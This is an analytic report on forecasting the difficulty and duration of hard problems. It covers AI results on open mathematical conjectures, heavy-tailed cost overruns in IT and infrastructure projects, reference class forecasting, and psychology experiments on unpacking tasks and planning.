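*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a much harder test, for which Bloom also chose the problems. He picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, for their apparent difficulty and interest. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

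In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts by GPT-6 Astra | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
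| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

These repeated attempts give rare direct evidence of whether problems take long to solve because they are hard or because of bad luck. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or 7 percent. If every conjecture had that chance per attempt, the probability of Astra solving problem 74 in all six attempts, as it did, would be about one in 7 million. So the conjectures differ greatly in difficulty, at least for this model. Luck also plays a part, since Astra solved problem 1 in only half its attempts, and its cheapest solution of problem 74 cost about a sixth as much as its most expensive.

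All 172 attempts on the 56 unsolved conjectures failed. If those conjectures all had the same chance of being solved per attempt, that chance was probably below 1.7 percent, since a higher one would have produced at least one success about 95 percent of the time. Bloom had put them on the same list as problem 74, which Astra solved every time. He had set no upper limit on difficulty and did not claim that the problems were equally hard, but a specialist's judgment that they were difficult did not show how much their difficulty varied.

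The unsolved conjectures may be easier than the test makes them look. Budgets and settings varied between attempts, and a system may find the right argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of a proof that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep known result from scratch.

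Spending more on the same model produced few additional solutions. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 each. All attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, or about $44,000 each. The count jumped a few weeks later. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Within three months of its selection, a quarter of Bloom's list had been solved and 51 conjectures were still open.

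### Do older problems hold out longer?

Some of the questions that AI systems settled in 2026 had been open for most of a century or longer.

| Question | Posed | Settled | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis, on the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread | 1859 | November 2026 | Proof |
| Erdős problem 1, on sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 1931 | By September 2026 | Counterexample |
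| The unit-distance conjecture, on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart | 1946 | May 2026 | Counterexample |

Erdős conjectured that the number of unit distances among n points in the plane can grow only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. Adamczewski and Bloom count the question among the famous problems of its field, with numerous papers and partial results. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more unit distances than the conjecture allows, using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Those who had tried to prove the conjecture were working on a false statement, so the effort already spent on the problem was a poor guide to how much more it needed.

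On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. He released the proof as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the dates of this and other results.

At the end of 2025, Laplace's rule would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6 percent chance of being solved within a year, compared with 1.8 percent for P versus NP, which is 112 years younger. The Riemann hypothesis has since been solved, while P versus NP is still open. One such case proves little, because under the rule about one in 200 conjectures as old as the Riemann hypothesis would be solved each year.

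Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) studied a larger sample in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. They collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI. These papers discuss 717 named open problems. The survey labels 510 of them (71 percent) as fully resolved, 329 with a proof and 181 with a disproof. It labels another 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear.

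Age made little difference. Of the 68 records that date from before 1990, at least 50 were fully resolved, which is 74 percent.

However, the survey can't show how often an attempt on an old problem succeeds. Researchers are more likely to write a paper when they have solved something, and abandoned attempts leave no record. If AI systems failed on old problems ten times as often as on new ones, the papers could still show similar shares of success. The year is also missing for 388 of the 717 records, and those may differ from the rest. Jin and colleagues used an AI model to label each problem from the papers' descriptions, without checking the mathematics. Their list of old resolved problems includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 and Nagell proved in the 1940s, so at least one entry was not open.

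The evidence shows only that, among the problems authors chose to report on, age did not distinguish the solved ones from the unsolved ones. A proper test would need a list fixed in advance, with a date for each problem and a record of every failure. FrontierMath Erdős has a fixed list and records the failures, and Bloom's site gives each problem's history, so somebody could now compare the ages of the 17 solved conjectures with those of the other 51.

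### Failures that nobody reports

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell from a list of solved problems how hard the typical problem is. Tao told Patel that, in systematic studies, an AI tool solves any given problem perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the time. At a 1 percent rate, someone who tries 700 problems can expect to solve about seven, and readers who see only those seven may conclude that the whole class has become easy.

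Four efforts did report how many problems they tried.

| Effort | Problems tried | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | 5 new full or partial solutions | 0.7% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements already written in Lean | 9 solved | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 2 solved | 3% |
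| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems in many fields | 372 families of results | about 9% |

The percentages do not show a trend, because each team chose different problems and spent different amounts on them. Some also rest on generous counts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine solutions of May 2026 covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. OpenAI's 372 families of manuscripts do not necessarily correspond to 372 problems, and within days the company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised fourteen.

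Still, at least nine in ten problems went unsolved in each of these efforts. The failures in the first row are less informative than the others, because Aletheia's checker rejected 488 answers and no mathematician read them.

AI systems have done much better on problems with known short proofs. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave five systems ten questions that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, for $36 in total, and the best system answered nine. Astra had solved only 3 percent of Bloom's 68 conjectures with up to $300 for each. Part of the gap is because Bloom's conjectures required proofs in Lean, while First Proof accepted proofs in ordinary language. But research problems clearly vary so much in difficulty that the same model can solve most of one set and almost none of another.

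### Is what is hard for people hard for machines?

If AI systems and people found different problems hard, AI failures would be little evidence of difficulty in general. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared human and AI difficulty on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need some programming. They measured human difficulty as the geometric mean of the five fastest solve times recorded by the site, counted from each problem's publication. For AI difficulty, they used 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations and divided the amount of text generated in all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes.

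They were testing an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that machines are faster on small problems but lose their advantage as problems get harder. In their version:

machine effort = a × (human time)^b

Gowers's idea requires b above 1, but b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations with usable data. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long took the model only about 4.4 times as much effort. By this measure, difficulty varies less for machines than for people. If human times had a Pareto tail with α = 0.5, GPT-5.4's effort would have a lighter tail, with α of about 0.5/0.64, or 0.78.

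This holds only where the models usually succeed, because Holmes and Schmitt left out every problem that a model solved less than half the time. They also found that the chance of success falls roughly exponentially with human time. Suppose it is 50 percent on a problem that takes people three hours, which is within the range they estimate for the strongest models in April 2026. On a problem that takes 30 hours, the chance would be (1/2)¹⁰, so the model would need about 1,000 attempts on average for one success. At that point machine effort is growing much faster than any power of human time. A model can therefore solve moderately hard problems with surprisingly little effort and still make no progress on the hardest.

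Human and machine difficulty are related but not the same. For GPT-5.4, human solving time accounts for only about half of the variation in the logarithm of machine effort. The human times are also rough, since a fast solver may have started hours after the puzzle appeared. Puzzles with a numerical answer also differ from conjectures that need a proof.

There is strong evidence that open problems differ enormously in difficulty for AI systems, and a little weaker evidence that they do for people. Most of it comes from combinatorics and number theory, where AI has done especially well, so the range of difficulty may be different in other fields. A problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty because old problems include both neglected ones and ones that have defeated generations of specialists. A forecaster would learn more from how many people have seriously tried a problem and what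 tools they used.

The same spread makes it risky to extrapolate from a burst of solutions, because the easiest problems are usually solved first. AI solved about fifty Erdős problems before Tao saw the solutions dry up. On Bloom's list of 68 conjectures, the number solved rose from five to 17 between 1 September and 29 October 2026. At that pace the other 51 would be solved in about eight months, but the pace should slow unless stronger models or much more computing power arrive.

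## Do engineering projects have heavy-tailed overruns?

Large engineering projects usually have a budget and a completion date before work starts, and someone records the final cost, so it is possible to measure how wrong the forecast was. The records of conjectures don't allow this, because mathematicians rarely write down when they expect to prove one. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has spent more than two decades collecting these figures for engineering projects.

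### The tail of IT costs

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from 29 firms that agreed to share their records, and the rest came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The team could compare actual cost with estimated cost for 4,677 of the projects.

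The median overrun ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8, almost the same as Bernhardsson found for small software tasks. *Author's clarification* (2023), a correction to the paper, reports that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects (40 percent) went over budget and 495 (11 percent) cost more than twice their budget. The worst was a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

To fit the tail, the team tried many possible starting points, fitted a power law to the projects beyond each one, and kept the starting point with the closest fit. The best one was at twice the budget. The exponent they print, 2.3, describes the density, which corresponds to α = 1.3 for the survival function:

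Pr(ratio > x, given that it exceeds 2) = (x/2)^(−1.3)

According to this curve, about one in eight projects that reach twice their planned cost end up exceeding ten times that plan. Statistical tests rejected a lognormal fit to the data but did not reject a power law.

With α = 1.3, the mean overrun is finite but its variance is infinite, which makes a contingency budget unreliable. A company with many projects might hold a reserve equal to its average past overrun and expect overruns above and below that average to cancel out. But halving the typical error in the average takes about twenty times as many projects, compared with four times as many if the variance were finite. If α were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite too. The average overrun would then tend to rise as the company completed more projects, so a reserve based on past overruns would eventually be too small.

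The sponsor of a single project can still use percentiles, which exist for any distribution. On the fitted curve, a 95 percent chance of staying within budget requires a budget of about 3.6 times the estimate, and a 99 percent chance requires about 12 times. In practice, sponsors cancel projects long before costs become infinite, so the infinite variance is a reason to distrust averages, as it was with Bernhardsson's curve.

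### Which projects go furthest over budget?

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types, with costs adjusted for inflation. The table shows nine of the types.

| Project type | Number | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
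| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Nuclear plants and IT projects both have large average overruns, but for different reasons. More than half of nuclear plants run over by more than 50 percent, whereas most IT projects finish close to budget and a minority go far over it. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, say that the 18 percent of IT projects in the last column ran over by 447 percent on average. The other 82 percent must then have averaged about 10 percent under budget. Doubling every estimate would therefore remove much of the error for nuclear plants, but not for IT projects.

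IT also has the heaviest tail in the strict sense. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) report in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* that it is the only one of the 23 types with α of 1 or less.

A separate study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries gives a similar ranking. According to Boston University's *Investment Risk for Energy Infrastructure Construction Is Highest for Nuclear Power Plants*, solar was the least risky. Across all the projects, the average one cost 40 percent more than expected and took almost two years longer.

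Flyvbjerg attributes the differences to *modularity*. A module is a unit whose parts depend strongly on each other but only weakly on other units. A solar farm is built from many identical panels, so a fault in one panel affects only that panel, and crews get faster with practice. Most nuclear plants are designed for one site, so crews have less repetition to learn from, and a problem in one part can hold up the rest.

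The 2022 paper tested a related idea in a simulation of an IT system with 300 components. About half the components had no links to others, while one had links to 75. One random component ran over, and the overrun spread through the links. After 5,000 runs, total costs had a power-law tail with α = 1.5. But the simulation let the first component run over by up to 280 times its cost, to match the largest overrun in the data. The simulation shows how a large overrun can spread through linked parts, but it doesn't explain what causes the first one.

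The evidence for modularity is weaker than the contrast between solar and nuclear suggests. The 2026 paper treats solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission as modular, and finds α = 2.63 for them and 0.97 for everything else. These four types also have the lowest average overruns, and no accepted measure of modularity exists to check the classification. Pipelines make up 71 percent of the modular group, yet their overruns are almost identical to those of roads, which the paper puts in the other group. More than half of the other group are IT projects, so its infinite mean may come from IT alone.

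### How far can the fits be trusted?

The value of α depends on where the tail starts. In the 2022 data it is 2.2 if the tail includes every project over budget, 1.3 if it starts at twice the budget, and below 1 if it starts between about 7 and 19 times the budget. A true power law would give roughly the same α at each starting point. The fall in α makes a lognormal look unlikely, since a lognormal's tail gets thinner further out, but the far tail contains few projects. On the fitted curve, only about 60 of the 4,677 projects would cost more than ten times their budget, and the actual number is somewhat higher. Whether the mean is finite depends on these few cases.

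The team split the data by size, type, source and duration and found no significant difference between the tails. This rules out the obvious mixtures as the source of the heavy tail, including the effect of tiny projects, whose ratios can easily become huge. But two projects that look the same on paper can still differ greatly in difficulty.

Cost overruns are also a poor guide to delays. Delays in the 962 projects for which the team had schedules had a lighter tail, with α = 2.3, so both their mean and variance are finite. Among projects that take more than twice as long as planned, about one in 40 would take more than ten times as long, compared with one in eight for cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found the same gap in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. The worst sixth cost 200 percent more than planned on average but took only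 about 70 percent longer. Moderate delays are common, however. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), *Overspend?*, a typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than expected. A forecaster who applied the cost tail to research schedules would probably expect too many extreme delays.

Selection probably makes overruns look smaller than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms that the team approached shared their data, and firms with careful records may also run their projects better. The data also leave out every cancelled project. The overruns are measured from the final decision to go ahead, while researchers often have to give a date long before they have a final plan.

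### Estimates kept low to win approval

Overruns can come from deception as well as misjudgment. According to the International Transport Forum (2015), Flyvbjerg thinks the main cause of overruns in infrastructure is deliberate deception by people who benefit if the project goes ahead. He calls this *strategic misrepresentation*. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives the example of cities competing for national money to build railways, where a city that submits an honest estimate loses to one that submits a dishonest estimate.

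Suppose a city's engineers expect a tram line to take ten years, but officials submit a plan for six. If the line opens after ten years, the records show a delay of 67 percent even though the engineers were right. Researchers who promise a result within a three-year grant may have the same incentive to understate how long the work will take.

Selection can produce the same delay even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams propose projects that will each take ten years, and their estimates vary randomly around the true figure, with σ = 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. If the funder picks the team with the shortest schedule, the winning estimate will typically be about 6.4 years, even though the teams are not optimistic on average.

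Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical errors can't explain the overruns, because they would average out to about zero. That argument is not convincing when costs are skewed, because accurate estimates of the median cost still produce a positive average overrun. The median overrun is better evidence of bias. Half of the rail projects in his data ran over by more than about 40 percent, which points to low estimates, whether from optimism or deception. The median IT project was on budget, so the large average overrun for IT projects is weak evidence of bias.

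Other researchers put more weight on error. In *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues describe a long dispute in which Peter Love and others blame overruns on complexity and uncertainty and point out that estimators can be pessimistic too. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply to Love in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that good practice starts with defining and measuring overruns consistently. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question far from settled.

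### Forecasting from past projects

*Reference class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg describes three steps, which he developed for the UK Department for Transport:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one. For roads, he used 172 projects.
2. Work out how far those projects ran over. Of the roads, 40 percent ran over by at most 10 percent, and 80 percent by at most 32 percent.
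3. Place the new project in that distribution, and raise its estimate according to how much risk the sponsor accepts. A motorway with an estimate of £100 million needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80 percent chance.

The increases are larger for rail, at 40 and 57 percent. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the method as moving the planner's best guess toward the class average and widening the range around it.

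The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25 percent for contingency and optimism, giving about £320 million. Using the overruns of past rail projects, the consultants Ove Arup estimated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50 percent chance of being enough, and one of £400 million an 80 percent chance. They warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the project was still at an early stage.

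Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, tested the method on 107 British and American projects. Britain had made it mandatory for large projects, and its average overrun fell from 38 to 5 percent. British projects finished within budget 12 percent more often than their target probability, while American projects, planned without the method, did so 17 percent less often than theirs.

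This is good evidence that the method makes budgets more realistic, but it doesn't show that planners became better at telling which projects would go wrong. Adding 32 percent to every budget would by itself cut the average overrun from 38 percent to about 5 percent. The comparison also relies on an older government review for the 38 percent figure, because the original British records no longer exist. And a larger budget may lead to more spending, since contractors have less reason to save money that is already available, so the overrun can shrink while the project gets more expensive.

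Other tests of reference class forecasting have mostly been favorable. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method predicted both cost and time better than Monte Carlo simulation. One likely reason is that past totals include work that planners forgot to list. However, Cantarelli and colleagues note that the test used data from a single construction project. They also describe a study of Turkish buildings in which reference classes were most accurate early on, but other statistical methods did better once the design was finished. In Iceland, a researcher found no clear reason to adopt the method for transport projects, perhaps because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

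### Why research is harder

The method works best for projects that are new to the people planning them but familiar elsewhere, such as a city's first tram. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Even for infrastructure, the hardest part is finding good projects with valid data, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Few research fields keep comparable records.

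Unfinished work is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 similar research programmes start together, and 50 are abandoned after five years. By year ten, 30 of the others have succeeded and 20 are still running.

| Method | Estimated chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|
| Count only finished programmes | 100% |
| Kaplan–Meier, with those that gave up counted until they stopped | 60% |
| Count every programme that started | 30% |

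A list of finished projects gives the first answer, but the last one is right for someone starting a new programme. The Kaplan–Meier method instead estimates how long the problem would take if nobody gave up. It assumes that the teams that stopped would have done as well as those that carried on, which is unlikely if they stopped because the work was going badly. In that case, the chance of success with persistence is between 30 and 60 percent, and the records alone cannot narrow the range.

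## Does breaking a task into parts correct the estimate?

Planners without a good record of similar projects must work from the details of the task, and the usual advice is to break it into parts. Kahneman's curriculum team gives reason to doubt this advice, because it already had an outline when it forecast two years for a job that took eight. But listing the parts may remind people of work they would forget if they pictured the project as a whole.

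Psychologists have tested two ways of breaking a task into parts. In *unpacking*, people list the parts, or read such a list, and then estimate how long the whole task will take. In *segmentation*, they estimate each part separately and the researcher adds up the figures. Both usually produce longer estimates, which helps only if the original estimates were too short.

### Why naming the parts adds time

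The idea comes from research on probability. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, which holds that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

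P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

In a later version of the theory, splitting A into parts A₁ and A₂ can raise its support but not lower it:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Peetz, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Bigger Not Better*, give the example of death from natural causes. People judge it more likely when they estimate cancer, heart disease, kidney failure and other causes one by one than when they give a single figure. Naming the causes brings overlooked possibilities to mind and makes the others more vivid. Suppose the support for natural causes, meaning how strong the evidence for them seems, is 3, and the support for unnatural causes is 1. The judged probability of a natural death is then 75 percent. If naming some diseases raises the support for natural causes to 4, the judged probability rises to 80 percent, although the actual chance has not changed.

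In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans reported five experiments on whether breaking a task into parts changes people's estimates of how long it will take. In one, people forecast how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer forecasts. Other experiments used getting ready for a date, and formatting a document to match a printed copy, where the parts included italics and special characters. People who broke a task into parts were less likely to underestimate the time it took. According to Wiese and colleagues, the method helped less when a task had few parts, which would make sense if it works by reminding people of things they had left out.

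Peetz and colleagues point out that Kruger and Evans used only tasks that people underestimated to begin with, so their results cannot show whether unpacking corrects estimates or lengthens all of them. They also note that unpacking didn't usually make estimates better at predicting who would take longer. The British infrastructure budgets raised the same doubt.

Checklists do the same job for project planners. In one comparison, forecasts made with a checklist were 10 percent too low on average, compared with 38 percent for those made without one. Organizations that use checklists may also plan more carefully in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

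### Adding up the parts

Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt tested segmentation in three experiments, published in 2008. In the first, two groups estimated how long the same six office tasks would take, such as delivering letters, making phone calls and proofreading. One group gave a single estimate for the first three tasks and separate estimates for the last three. The other group did the reverse.

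| Average error | Separate estimates, added up | One estimate for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9% and 10% too high | 2% and 5% too high |
| Second experiment | 0% and 8% too low | 13% and 26% too low |

*The two figures in each cell are for the two groups*

The separate estimates added up to more in both experiments. This removed most of the error in the second, where people underestimated the work, and increased it in the first, where they already allowed slightly too much time. (The sum is also safe to use only if each figure is a mean, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen showed.)

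Rounding could explain the gap. Someone who rounds each of ten seven-minute jobs up to ten minutes gets a total of 100 minutes, but a single estimate of 70 needs no rounding. Forsyth and Burt had already run two experiments on rounded estimates, reported in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation* (2006). In the third experiment of the 2008 paper, people marked a time line instead of naming a number. The separate estimates still added up to more than the single estimate, so rounding is probably not the main cause.

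A better explanation may be that people overestimate short tasks. Thomas, Newstead and Handley (2004), in *The Impact of Prior Task Experience on Bias in Predictions of Duration*, asked students to predict how long they would take to build a toy castle or parts of it. Students who had already built the whole castle expected to need 28 seconds for one wall and took 19. They expected to need about four minutes for the main building and took three. But students who had built only the wall expected the whole castle to take about seven minutes, and it took them more than nine. Dividing a long task into short ones therefore produces parts that people tend to overestimate.

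Thomas and colleagues suspect that people start from the length of the task they have just done and adjust too little. In their second experiment, students who had first solved an unrelated half-minute puzzle underestimated the time to build the castle by about a third. Students who had built the wall first underestimated it by almost as much.

These tasks took seconds or minutes, and the pattern may not hold for professional work. At SiP, for example, the shortest tasks typically ran over their estimates.

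The gap between estimates for the parts and for the whole appears even when people estimate how long past tasks took. In the first study in Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, 381 people listened to a song and a news report and filled in a questionnaire. They then estimated how long each had taken and, immediately afterwards, how long the whole study had taken. Their estimates for the whole were typically about 15 percent too short, but their estimates for the parts summed to about 19 percent too much. Hope of finishing early can't explain this gap, because the tasks were already over.

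Roy and colleagues also found that the first estimate influenced the later ones. People who heard the news report first gave longer estimates for it, for the questionnaire and for the whole study than people who heard the song first. The researchers suggest that unpacking may sometimes work because a person who starts with a short part guesses high and carries the error over to the total, without thinking more deeply about the work.

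### Longer estimates can be worse

Peetz and colleagues tested the effect of breaking a forecast into parts when the original forecast is about right. Students forecast their spending, and some first listed what they expected to buy.

| Average spending ($) | Forecast without a list | Actual | Forecast with a list | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
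| A vacation | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |

Listing the purchases almost removed the error for the week. For the weekend and the vacation, students' estimates had been more accurate but still too low, and listing the purchases made them too high by a larger amount.

The researchers also compared the week's lists with what students later reported buying. Students expected 3.8 purchases on average and made 3.6, but only 1.8 were on both lists. The totals nearly matched because unplanned purchases took the place of planned ones that never happened. Omissions from a construction plan are rarely offset this way, since a builder who forgot the drains can't make up the time by leaving out another necessary part. The sample was also small, because 53 of the 119 students did not complete the follow-up.

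Unpacking can even shorten an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, varied which parts they named:

| Task | Part named, and average estimate | Nothing named | Part named, and average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a dictionary entry | Italics and bold: 6.2 minutes | 8.5 minutes | Phonetic symbols: 12.7 minutes |
| Getting ready for a date | Putting on the chosen clothes: 49 minutes | 58 minutes | Taking off jogging clothes: 74 minutes |

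In the first task, people gave lower estimates when the named part was quick and higher ones when it was slow. In the second, the named parts were similar but came at the start or the end of the evening's preparations. People who read about the last step didn't forget the earlier ones, but they allowed about 9 minutes for each activity, compared with 14 among those who read about the first step. Naming parts that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, made no significant difference. Nobody carried out these tasks, so we don't know which estimates were accurate. Still, the results imply that spelling out only the routine steps of a research plan, such as writing up results, could make the forecast shorter.

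Other studies found no benefit from unpacking, though reviewers disagree on which ones. Roy and colleagues and Wiese and colleagues both list Byram (1997) as a study where unpacking did not help. Byram also found that asking people to consider possible problems did not change their forecasts. Connolly and Dean (1997) studied estimates for software-writing tasks. Wiese and colleagues list it among the studies where unpacking did not work, while Roy and colleagues list it among those where unpacking lengthened estimates and helped.

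Detailed planning can make people more optimistic. Wiese and colleagues cite Buehler and Griffin (2003) for this effect, and the essay *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment with Christmas shoppers. People who had to plan where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

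Kruger and Evans's shoppers gave longer forecasts after listing the people they had to buy for. A list of names shows how much work there is. A schedule of shopping trips is closer to a story in which every trip goes as planned, and a person imagining it may forget to allow for a shop that has sold out. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite later research that fits this reading, in which thinking concretely about obstacles lengthened estimates and thinking concretely about plans shortened them.

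Moher's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, reported five studies and found that unpacking has less effect on tasks in the distant future, because people think of their steps more abstractly. This matters for research, where milestones are often years away. Carney and Ülkümen, in *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that the effect also depends on what people think causes the uncertainty. They gave 1,150 people the same recipe, written as 5 steps or as 15, after an article that presented cooking as a game of either chance or skill. The longer list raised the estimated cooking time only among those who had read about chance. In their other study, of people's own projects, more steps were associated with shorter estimates when people attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge.

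Missing knowledge is the main source of uncertainty in much research. A scientist may feel that each extra step in the plan makes the route clearer, and so become more confident in an early date. Carney and Ülkümen did not measure how long the projects took, so they don't show which forecasts were too short.

Martin Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, gave online workers two surveys, one of which asked them to unpack a to-do list, and found no significant reduction in the planning fallacy. A single null result does not outweigh the experiments that found longer estimates, but it adds to the doubt about how reliably longer estimates are more accurate.

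### Hours of work and the finishing date

Wiese and colleagues distinguish *performance time*, the time spent working on a task, from *completion time*, when the task is finished. People underestimate completion time more often, because interruptions, other duties and procrastination delay the finish without adding any work. Someone who lists every part of the task and estimates each one correctly can therefore still get the date wrong.

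Backward planning starts from the last step and works back to the present. Project management guides recommend it, and Wiese and colleagues ran the first experiments on it. They asked students to plan a task backward, forward, or in any order, and then predict when they would finish.

| Expected finish | Backward | Forward | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for a date (imagined), minutes before 8 p.m. | 31 | 43 | 45 |
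| Essay due in two weeks (imagined), days before the deadline | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Student's own project, days before the deadline | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Backward planners expected to finish later in the first three studies, but they didn't expect to spend significantly more time working. They seem to have allowed more time for things outside the task. They also expected more obstacles in the first two studies, but not in the third. In a fourth study, which compared forecasts with actual finishing dates, the backward planners' forecasts were less biased.

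The gain was about a day on tasks that lasted up to a month. Backward planning also requires a known last step, such as handing in the essay. Someone trying to prove a conjecture knows what the last line of the proof must say but usually not what comes just before it.

### Every task or every job

The closest thing to an unpacking experiment on research forecasts is a set of surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, the group behind the survival curve for conjectures, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Some researchers gave dates for *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for *full automation of labor*, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded cases where being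 human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

The researchers who answered the question about labor had first forecast when machines would be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They had also named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labor | Ratio of the two waits |
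|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |

The researchers put full automation of jobs 69 to 104 years after high-level machine intelligence. If every job consists of tasks, it should come no later, because machines that can do every task can do every job. In 2023, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027 and full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037, which are 4 and 14 years after the survey. At both levels of probability, the waits were three and a half to four times as long for the questions about jobs.

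The survey team wrote, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts," and added that it looks like a framing effect if the two terms mean the same event. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes them in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, considers another reading, in which researchers expect people to keep at least one job closed to AI. A LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, drew a similar suggestion that high costs, legal limits and a preference for human workers could delay automation after AI becomes capable of the work. These are reasons adoption might be slow, whereas the questions asked only about feasibility. But respondents may not have followed the instructions, especially with a word like "occupation", which suggests employers, licences and customers.

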